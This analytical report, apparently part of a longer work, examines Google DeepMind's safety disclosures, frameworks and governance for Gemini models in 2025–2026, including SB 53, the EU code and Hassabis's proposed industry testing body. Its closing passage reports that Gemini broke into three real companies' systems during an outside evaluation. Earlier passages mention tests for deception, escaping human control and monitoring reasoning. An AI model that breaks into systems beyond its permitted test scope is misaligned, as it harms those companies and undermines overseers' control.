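Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model uses more computing power on a question and explores several hypotheses at once. Google sells it to subscribers on its most expensive plan, Google AI Ultra.

The last column of the table shows which laws applied when each model came out. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

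| Model | First public access | Model card | Separate Frontier Safety Framework report | Publication delay (days) | Outside testers | Laws in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 Aug 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 | None, but full results in the card | 0 | Used, not named | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Nov 2025, probably the 18th | Nov 2025, day not given | Probably 0 | Named in the launch post | EU |
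| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 4 Dec 2025 | Added to the Gemini 3 Pro card, date unknown | None | Unknown | Mentioned, not named | EU |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 12 Feb 2026 | Covered in the 3.1 Pro card | None | Probably 7 | Not mentioned | EU, California |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | Feb 2026, probably the 19th | None | Probably 0 | Not mentioned | EU, California |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | May 2026, day not given | None | 0 to 12 | Not mentioned | EU, California |
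| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash | Day unknown | Undated | None listed | Unknown | Unknown | EU, California |

Several of these delays are estimates, because Google dates most of the later cards only by month. According to a note on an anonymous copy of the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google posted the card and withdrew it a few hours before the launch. This source is weak, but it suggests that the card was ready in time. A web link in the 3.1 Pro card contains a tracking code generated on 19 February, so Google cannot have finished that version before that date.

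The evidence conflicts on whether Google published a safety card for Gemini 3.5 Flash at launch. Van Weelie (2026), in *Google Releases Gemini 3.5 Flash*, dates the release to 19 May. The newsletter *Model Drop* complained that Google launched the model without a safety card. It also faulted Google for not disclosing classifications under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's policy, so the newsletter may not have checked carefully. A tracking code in the card dates from 15 May, so Google was probably preparing the card before the launch, but could still have published it some days late.

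Google's record on first model cards improved. Every delay in the table that can be estimated is far shorter than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its record on fuller reports is poorer, since in July 2026 Google DeepMind still listed a Frontier Safety Framework report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Two well-documented releases

The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think shows that Google could publish a 20-page document on launch day, including findings that were awkward for the company. Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could not rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level.

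Google based this judgement mainly on the work of eight internal and seven external experts, who went through the stages an attacker with few resources would have to complete. They thought the model gave substantial help with some stages compared with searching the web. Google therefore added safeguards, including blocks on dangerous answers, usage monitoring and the power to close abusive accounts. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch.

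By then Google had given only interim results from the outside testers on weapons and cyber attacks, and the testers were still checking for deceptive behaviour. So the public again got a model before outside testing was finished, but this time Google disclosed that in the model card.

The documents for Gemini 3 Pro were better still. Google wrote in its launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that it had given UK AISI early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It had given TIME the same four names in August, but this time it published them itself on the day of the release, which is close to what the parliamentarians had asked for.

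Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outside testers examined a similar, earlier version of the model and that their findings informed the decision on whether the model had reached a critical level. If so, the findings could have affected the release. The testers for radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, though they found its answers too incomplete to give significant help.

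The company also drew on a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks related to a biological threat, some with help from language models and some with only the internet. Such a trial comes closer to measuring real danger than question-and-answer tests do, because much laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. But the results were preliminary, and the Gemini model in the trial was 2.5 Pro.

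Google also delayed Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety testing. It gave testers access at the November launch and opened the mode to subscribers sixteen days later, on 4 December. The delay was short, and a premium mode matters less to Google than its main model, but Google evidently could hold back a product for testing during a major launch.

### The September 2025 framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, between these two releases. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented it as the company's most comprehensive approach yet. It added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale misuse of a model's ability to change what people believe and do. It also redefined some older levels.

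Under version 2.0, a model reached the critical level for cyber attacks if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. Under version 3.0, it has to provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind made a similar change to the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Previously, a model reached that level if it could significantly assist someone with few resources, greatly increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. The new definition also covers people with moderate resources, but it depends on the additional harm Google expects in a set of reference scenarios.

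The company's reason is sensible, since harm is what matters and a model may know a great deal about viruses without making an attack more likely. But an outside expert could at least dispute a figure such as a tenfold fall in cost, whereas the new levels depend on estimates of harm that Google itself calls highly uncertain.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons under the old rules. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new ones, although it scored higher on one set of biology questions and about the same on a virology test. Google said that the new threshold was better calibrated to real-world harm, and that further analysis had shown that the older model never reached the critical level. Both claims may be right, and Google kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro anyway. But a reader who compared the two documents could easily conclude that the newer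 model was less dangerous, when part of the difference came from the new definition of the threshold.

In the cyber tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original set, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its technical report. Google had since made a few of the challenges harder, so the real improvement was probably larger. Google also wrote 13 new challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level.

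The main change in publication was in Google DeepMind's practice. The company released a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro in the same month as the model.

### February 2026: the upgraded Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In December Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* had called the previous version's 45.1% "unprecedented".

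Google published no safety results with the upgrade. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card. He said it "seems nuts" to skip one after such a jump in capabilities, and that companies that disclose nothing should not escape the scrutiny that companies disclosing risks receive.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Google's response in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. After correcting an initial statement, the company said that the upgrade did not technically trigger the Frontier Safety Framework's requirements. It added that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly.

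This is the "experimental" defence of 2025 in a new form, and it was arguably weaker. Google DeepMind had written in its November report that it would assess a later version of a model again if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A score that nearly doubled in ten weeks seems clearly to meet that condition.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google on other grounds. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could already get similar results by running the existing model many times and combining the answers. On that view, the upgrade added little danger, and companies should test every model assuming users will spend heavily on it. Mowshowitz replied that a ready-made version does help a malicious user, because working out how to spend the money well is a large part of the difficulty.

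Brown's defence also assumed that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It actually ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google had not yet announced, so for about a week subscribers were using a model for which Google had published neither a name nor a safety document. At the end of the month, Google's *Gemini Drop February 2026* (2026) presented 3.1 Pro and Deep Think as a single release.

The delayed results were reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below every alert threshold except the one for cyber attacks, which earlier models had already passed. Deep Think did considerably worse on cyber attacks than the ordinary mode once staff accounted for its higher running costs. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google seems to have had little to hide, and it could have avoided the criticism by publishing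 two pages of results a week earlier.

Google may have published something sooner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) now includes a sentence saying that tests in Deep Think mode gave results consistent with the original assessment. The sentence is undated and may concern only the December version. In any case, Calvin would not have learned much from one sentence.

### Thinner cards in 2026

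Google covered severe risks in about three pages of the 3.1 Pro card and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of its methods. Mowshowitz thought the summary was "way better than nothing" but "rather unacceptable" for a frontier model.

He was a little harsh in saying that Google gave no details of the model's gains in AI research. The card reports an average score of 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a good human solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, the model cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human expert's version. The model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently.

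Google concluded that neither result reached an alert threshold. It still did not say in the card what score would reach one, although the average had risen in less than a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.73.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies even more on earlier work. It reports extra tests for cyber attacks, but for the other risks the company reasoned from its results for 3.1 Pro. It judged that the new model had no material increase in the relevant abilities and was therefore "unlikely" to reach a critical level. To learn how Google tests for those risks, a reader has to go from this card to the one for 3.1 Pro and then to a report on a model released six months earlier.

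Reusing results is reasonable for a smaller model that does nothing new. Google had done so in December for Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). It is less convincing for 3.5 Flash, because Google advertised that model as better than 3.1 Pro at coding and working independently, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026). Those skills matter for automating AI research as well as for cyber attacks, but the 3.5 Flash card mentions new tests only for cyber attacks.

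According to its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, Google strengthened the model's safeguards against helping with cyber attacks and weapons, including with tools that examine the model's internal reasoning before it answers. Such safeguards may do more for public safety than a longer model card would, but outsiders can't judge them without published tests.

### The April 2026 framework

Google DeepMind updated the Frontier Safety Framework again on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* summarises two main changes. The company raised the security standard for models that could be misused, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It also introduced "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe.

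The new levels cover weapons, AI research and models that escape human control. In the last area, Google DeepMind had tested how well Gemini 3 Pro could act unnoticed and understand its own situation, but it had no explicit rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 includes such a rule, which partly fills the gap. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against the tracked levels.

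Other parts of the new version give the company more discretion. Google DeepMind now requires a fresh assessment of an updated model only under two conditions. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company must believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In the November report, the company described only the first condition. The second would have made its position on Deep Think much easier to defend, because the company could have accepted that the model was far stronger and still denied that it owed a new assessment.

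When a model passes an alert threshold, the company may respond by moving the threshold if it judges that the critical level is still distant. It may also consider what rival models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the added risk from releasing another model is "likely low". This argument about rivals has the same weakness as Hassabis's defence of publishing the Chinchilla research.

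### California's SB 53

In 2026, Google's framework stopped being purely voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that flagship models of this generation probably exceed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties:

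- They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
- Before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, they must publish a transparency report. A model card can serve as this report.
- The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
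- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

The law would have settled most of the arguments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it sets a deadline for each model's report and requires every report to cover the role of outsiders.

It also defines "deploy", the word that Google and the parliamentarians disagreed about, as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have relied on that exception for the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it asked users for feedback. But Google would have had to argue that evaluation was the main reason for giving the model to every free user of its app.

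Of the releases in the table, the upgraded Deep Think is the one whose compliance with this law is most doubtful. Google released it to paying subscribers on 12 February, six weeks after SB 53 took effect, and seems to have published the risk results about a week later. If the upgrade counts as a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, the report was late. Google would presumably answer that it had only changed how an existing model ran, but that is hard to reconcile with its decision to market Deep Think as part of Gemini 3.1. Whether the upgrade counts would depend on technical facts that Google has not published, such as how much further training the model had received.

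The 2026 model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash do not mention outside evaluators. Google may have published this information elsewhere, but readers cannot tell from the cards whether outsiders tested the models. PauseAI complained about the same problem in 2025.

The penalties are small for a company of Alphabet's size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion works out to roughly $1 million every minute and a half. Only California's attorney general can bring a case. Developers may also remove material from their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

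The law may matter more inside Google than in court. Since January 2026, Hassabis has been able to tell Pichai that releasing a model without the report would be illegal. But the law also gives companies a reason to write looser rules, because they now have to obey their own frameworks. The second condition that Google DeepMind added in April makes the company's framework harder to violate.

### The EU code of practice

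The EU's rules are stricter on the company but give the public less information. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign the code, but Google announced on 30 July that it would, while warning that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

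Signatories have to give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each such model by the time they place the model on the market. The report covers the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the model acceptable. A company acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

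A free release can count as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, so a label such as "experimental" would probably not have helped Google here either. But Google owes the full report only to the AI Office. It has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. Google could therefore fully satisfy the AI Office while publishing less detail about its models.

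The Commission's power to fine developers of these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, after the period in the table. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet the maximum would be more than $10 billion, enough that Pichai would have to consider it when setting a launch date. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came out one day before the EU's duties began, and the Act gives models already on the market by then until August 2027 to comply.

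Neither law applies in the United Kingdom, but British readers still benefit from SB 53 because anyone can read any report Google publishes online for California.

### Independent grades

Outside graders have generally put Google behind the best of its rivals and ahead of most of the industry. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of independent experts reads evidence about each company and grades it in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. In July 2025 Google DeepMind received a C minus, or 1.76 on a scale where an A is worth 4. In December it received a C, with 2.08. Anthropic came first both times with a C plus, and OpenAI came second.

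That improvement is modest, and the overall grade covers much more than whether Google publishes its documents on time. It includes the panel's view of whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AGI, an area where every company did badly. The experts rely largely on what companies disclose, so a company that does careful work in private will score worse than it deserves. The institute has called for a halt to the most advanced AI development, though the panel assigns the grades.

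Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took a narrower approach in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the public conduct of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight pledges of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% against an average of 53%, so Google did not come first here either. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

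This method is easier to check than an expert's overall impression, because anyone can compare a company's documents with the scheme. But as with the index, a zero may mean that a company did nothing or only that it disclosed nothing. The second explanation is quite plausible for model weight security, since a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. It is much less plausible for safety reports, because the companies promised to publish them.

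## 2026: Hassabis calls for outside rules and gives up daily control

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use Gemini for any lawful purpose, although Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind in 2014. In July he called for an outside body to test the industry's most powerful models. Three weeks later he gave up daily control of Google DeepMind.

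### The Pentagon agreement

The agreement allows the Pentagon to run Gemini models on its classified networks, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Google apparently signed it on Monday 27 April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that only hours earlier, more than 600 employees had asked Pichai in a public letter to refuse. Nolan puts the letter after the deal, but Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind safety researcher who signed the letter, also says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that it came first.

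The word "lawful" restricts the Pentagon less than it might seem. Turner told colleagues that American surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind, so the military could legally use Gemini to analyse data on huge numbers of people. He believed "lawful" purposes also included autonomous weapons. The contract includes language about what "should not" happen, but Turner says it isn't binding. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher at the laboratory, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

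In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and had committed to modifying its safety filters for the government. If so, the military's version of Gemini may behave differently from the one described in Google's model cards, and no public document will describe it. Google could fairly reply that nobody publishes the details of a classified system. The Seoul commitments also let a company give sensitive information to its home government instead of the public, though here that government is the customer.

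Google had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

### What Turner says he tried

Turner's account gives details and dates, but most of it has no independent confirmation. The New York Times reported on a petition he organised and a legal brief he helped to promote. He is the only source for his private conversations and for what happened to his proposal for the contract.

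Turner says he began in January 2026, after immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. On 9 February he contacted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner says none of the three replied.

On 25 February Turner was at a conference on AI ethics in Paris when he read that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to accept "all lawful use" of its models. He asked prominent scientists there to speak out. By his account, the organisers promised a vote of their members on a public statement and then dropped it. The next day he urged his colleagues, in an internal discussion channel, to "stand strong with Anthropic". Within a day or two about 250 employees had signed his petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.

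On 9 March Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case. The New York Times later reported that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. So the staff's pressure probably had some effect, if only for a few weeks.

Turner says senior managers assured him throughout March that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign. He didn't believe them and used his holiday to write a 25-page alternative. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-person review body, including two people from Google Cloud, would have advised Pichai and the chief scientist on contracts and could have delayed a deal by up to ten days. A yearly report to Google's AI staff would have disclosed any cases in which the executives overrode the body.

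This was far more modest than the ethics board with legal powers that DeepMind's founders had wanted in 2014. Turner's advisory body could only have made it embarrassing for Google to ignore it.

On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and proposed that Dean lead the body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that he would not hear back for months. He pressed the two senior staff for a decision and says they had not replied when Google signed, 26 days after his message to Hassabis.

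Hassabis did respond to the proposal, but he delegated it and, as far as Turner knows, never asked what became of it. Turner does not know what Hassabis said to Pichai in private and admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. The proposal could have made a difference only if Google had been willing to walk away.

Some of the London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May. Turner resigned in June, according to Nolan, and his story reached the press in mid-July. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, had also resigned over the deal.

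### How Google and Hassabis defended it

Turner says Google never announced the deal to its staff. Managers told worried employees that the military would get only "API access", which normally means a customer sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. Turner doubted that this would protect anyone, because he guessed Google would have to install servers inside a secure military network, where its staff could not see the requests.

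If Turner is right, the deal also weakens one of Google DeepMind's own safeguards. The Frontier Safety Framework proposes monitoring the model's written reasoning for deception, but he argues that a sealed military network would not, by default, have anyone trained to do this. The military might train its own staff for the job, but the public has no way to find out.

Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. The first claim is hard to accept from someone who co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed the ban on weapons. Hassabis may have meant only that nothing had changed since then. The newer principles require Google to weigh a project's benefits against its risks, and he may have believed that the deal passed that test. Turner answers that Google cannot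 weigh uses it will never hear about, which seems right.

Hassabis, Legg, Dean and DeepMind had also signed a public pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the distinction between selling a general-purpose model and supporting a weapon is a poor excuse when the customer wants such weapons and Google has given up its power to object. But he credits Google with withdrawing from the bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its reviewers could still stop some projects that were plainly about weapons.

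The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Hassabis by a slightly different standard in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026). He wrote that Hassabis is "not a king" and that it would have been acceptable to him if Pichai had simply overruled Hassabis. But he blamed Hassabis for acting as though nothing had happened.

Hassabis's views on governance may explain his response. Kirsch, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the 2014 ethics board held one informal meeting in 2015 and Google then effectively abandoned it. After Pichai refused to give DeepMind more independence, Hassabis focused on building "real trust" with Google instead. He came to believe that "safety isn't about governance structures", and that a board probably wouldn't do the right thing under pressure.

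He has a point, since a board can fail. But an executive faces the same pressure, and also has loyalty to his colleagues and a financial stake in the company. In this case, Hassabis spent years building a relationship that, on Turner's reading, led to a contract with no binding limits.

### The July essay

On 14 July Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a plan for the whole industry that relied on a governance structure. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. He thought researchers could solve the technical problems if they gave themselves enough time, but wrote, "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that."

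He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI version would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whichever country it comes from and whether or not its developer releases the weights.
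2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary at first.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology. It may also check whether the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

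The AI companies would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire top researchers and pay for a lot of computing power. Over time it would write its own secret tests, so developers could not train their models to pass them. Models below the frontier, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, which include his own, "if deemed necessary". He did not explain who would decide this or what evidence they would need.

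Hassabis told Axios in an interview that independent members would hold a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He had already spent months discussing the idea with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories. In June the administration had abruptly frozen Anthropic's strongest models with an export-control order, then taken two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

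Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted something stricter. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he proposed a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

### Objections to the plan

Mowshowitz collected reactions to the essay, and many of the critics thought Hassabis had described an emergency but asked for too little.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, complained that the body would find out whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". That is a little unfair, because under the later, compulsory version a model that failed could not go on sale in the United States. But Hassabis did not say what a company should do with a dangerous model it had already built. The company might keep using it internally, for example to develop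 its next model.

Soares also objected to the vague statement that "even the experts disagree". In his view, they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%, and readers deserved to know that. The essay mentions nuclear and biological threats and the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves, but it never mentions human extinction, the subject of a statement Hassabis signed in 2023.

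Aaron Scher, who favours an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, called the plan "far too little too late". He pointed out that it concentrates on models a company intends to release, when much of the danger comes from models it uses internally. He also doubted that the body could enforce a slowdown or check that everyone was complying. FINRA has power over brokers because American law generally requires them to join it. A voluntary body would have no such power over a laboratory that decided to carry on, least of all one in China.

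Mowshowitz was friendlier to the proposal and thought it an improvement, though he called it "the least you could do". He worried that the industry would come to control a regulator it paid for, and argued that a FINRA for AI would need a government regulator above it. Hassabis does call for federal oversight, so the two may mostly agree, but Hassabis doesn't say which agency would be in charge.

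Some critics wanted more than Hassabis proposed, but Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, thought existing laws and incentives were enough. Mowshowitz called this the "stupid dissent".

Scher's point about models inside the company is the hardest to answer, because it would apply even if everyone cooperated. His doubts about enforcement are also strong while testing is voluntary, but they are weaker once it becomes compulsory, since few developers could do without the American market.

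### What the plan implies about Google's own rules

The essay does not mention Gemini or the Frontier Safety Framework. Hassabis published it on his personal page and signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but he did not commit Google to anything in it.

He did imply that a company's own rules are not enough. He described an "extremely intense" commercial and geopolitical race, and wrote that public policy should encourage companies to be responsible. Outside rules make sense for a slowdown, because if Google alone stopped for six months, its rivals would overtake it, and Pichai would probably find someone else to run the laboratory. Competitors who agreed to stop might also break competition law, but a federally supervised body could perhaps arrange a pause legally.

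The race is a much weaker excuse for publishing safety documents late, because competitors learn little from a model card that they could not learn by using the model.

In the essay, Hassabis lists "publishing model cards with technical details" among the practices that frontier laboratories would "be encouraged to adopt". He sets no deadline and does not make publication a condition of release. California's SB 53 already did both, so Hassabis was asking for a weaker publication standard than the one Google already had to meet by law.

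He did not define "release" either. If an experimental version doesn't count, Google could have given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and shared it with the testers some weeks later. Otherwise, Google would have had to give the testers the model by 23 February for them to have their full 30 days. Pichai had just sped up the company's launches, so this deadline would have been a real constraint.

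Hassabis could have tried parts of the plan immediately. Google had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and it could have promised to give outside testers 30 days with every later model and to publish a model card on each launch day. Neither promise required a new American institution, though the testing promise would have needed Pichai's agreement.

Mowshowitz warned that calls for other people to act risk becoming "cheap talk". That may be too harsh on Hassabis, who had spent months lobbying for the idea. A week after the essay, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was growing. If Hassabis had concluded that he could not slow Google down from the inside, persuading governments to slow everyone down was a sensible use of his time.

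### The handover of 5 August

On 5 August Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the unit, including Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app. He became a senior vice-president but did not take over Hassabis's title of chief executive.

In the memo that Gruber (2026) quotes, Hassabis told his staff that AGI felt "close at hand". He wanted more "time and space" to think about the larger questions and to influence what happened next. He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he still ran.

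Pichai gave a similar reason. According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, he wrote that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally" and that the two had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. This reason is consistent with the essay, which Hassabis could promote more easily without a laboratory to run.

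But Pichai also wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Kavukcuoglu promised in his own memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change. He said his main task was to deliver the "ambitious Gemini roadmap" and wrote that the unit must work with "absolute intention and velocity". Three weeks earlier, Hassabis had complained that the field was not giving itself enough time.

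The title of chair probably gives Hassabis little formal power. In an independent company, the chair leads the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and its new head reports to Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would have few direct reports, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*. He would still advise Pichai and Kavukcuoglu, but he had given up the direct authority to tell staff to hold a model back.

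### Other explanations for the change

Journalists suggested several less flattering reasons. At its developer conference in May, Google had announced its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June, but it still wasn't out by August. Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding, which had become one of the most valuable uses of AI. A Google spokesperson admitted that the company needed to improve there.

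Google had also lost important people. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Dean and three other senior researchers left to found a start-up on the day of the reorganisation. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026), and the company did not attribute the leadership change to late models. Alphabet's shares closed about 4% lower.

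Another explanation is that Hassabis was the wrong person for a commercial job. Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* relays Reuters reports that some former colleagues felt he put science before near-term revenue. Three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. His allies inside Google rejected the criticism. Google Cloud leaders reportedly welcomed Kavukcuoglu because they expected him to aim Gemini more directly at products.

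A former employee told Nolan more bluntly that Hassabis was "known but not seen", and an engineer said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini part of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. These complaints come from a handful of anonymous people at a company with low morale, so they may not be representative.

*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) combines several of these explanations. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said nobody had forced him out. He had been handing his work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. The timing roughly matches Pichai's decision in June 2025 to make Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting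 lines away from Hassabis, which would look much the same from outside whether he wanted it or not.

Hassabis's memo supports the idea of a gradual handover. According to 9to5Google, he wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". A source also told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis had.

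This affects how much responsibility Hassabis bears for Google's record. He was probably not closely involved in the decisions about the upgraded Deep Think in February 2026 and the thinner model cards that followed. He may have been more involved in those about the late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before Kavukcuoglu's promotion, though Kavukcuoglu had signed that launch post too. As chief executive, Hassabis could still have insisted on prompt publication in either year, so he remains partly responsible for both.

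Many staff thought the change made the laboratory less independent. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google disputed this and said the unit would keep its research autonomy and separate leadership. Dean was more open about the limits of working for a public company. He told the New York Times that his start-up might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

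### The Gemini intrusions

In May 2026 Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a test by Irregular, a firm that AI developers hire to evaluate their models. Google learned of the intrusions in late July but did not confirm them publicly until 18 September, after journalists had asked about them.

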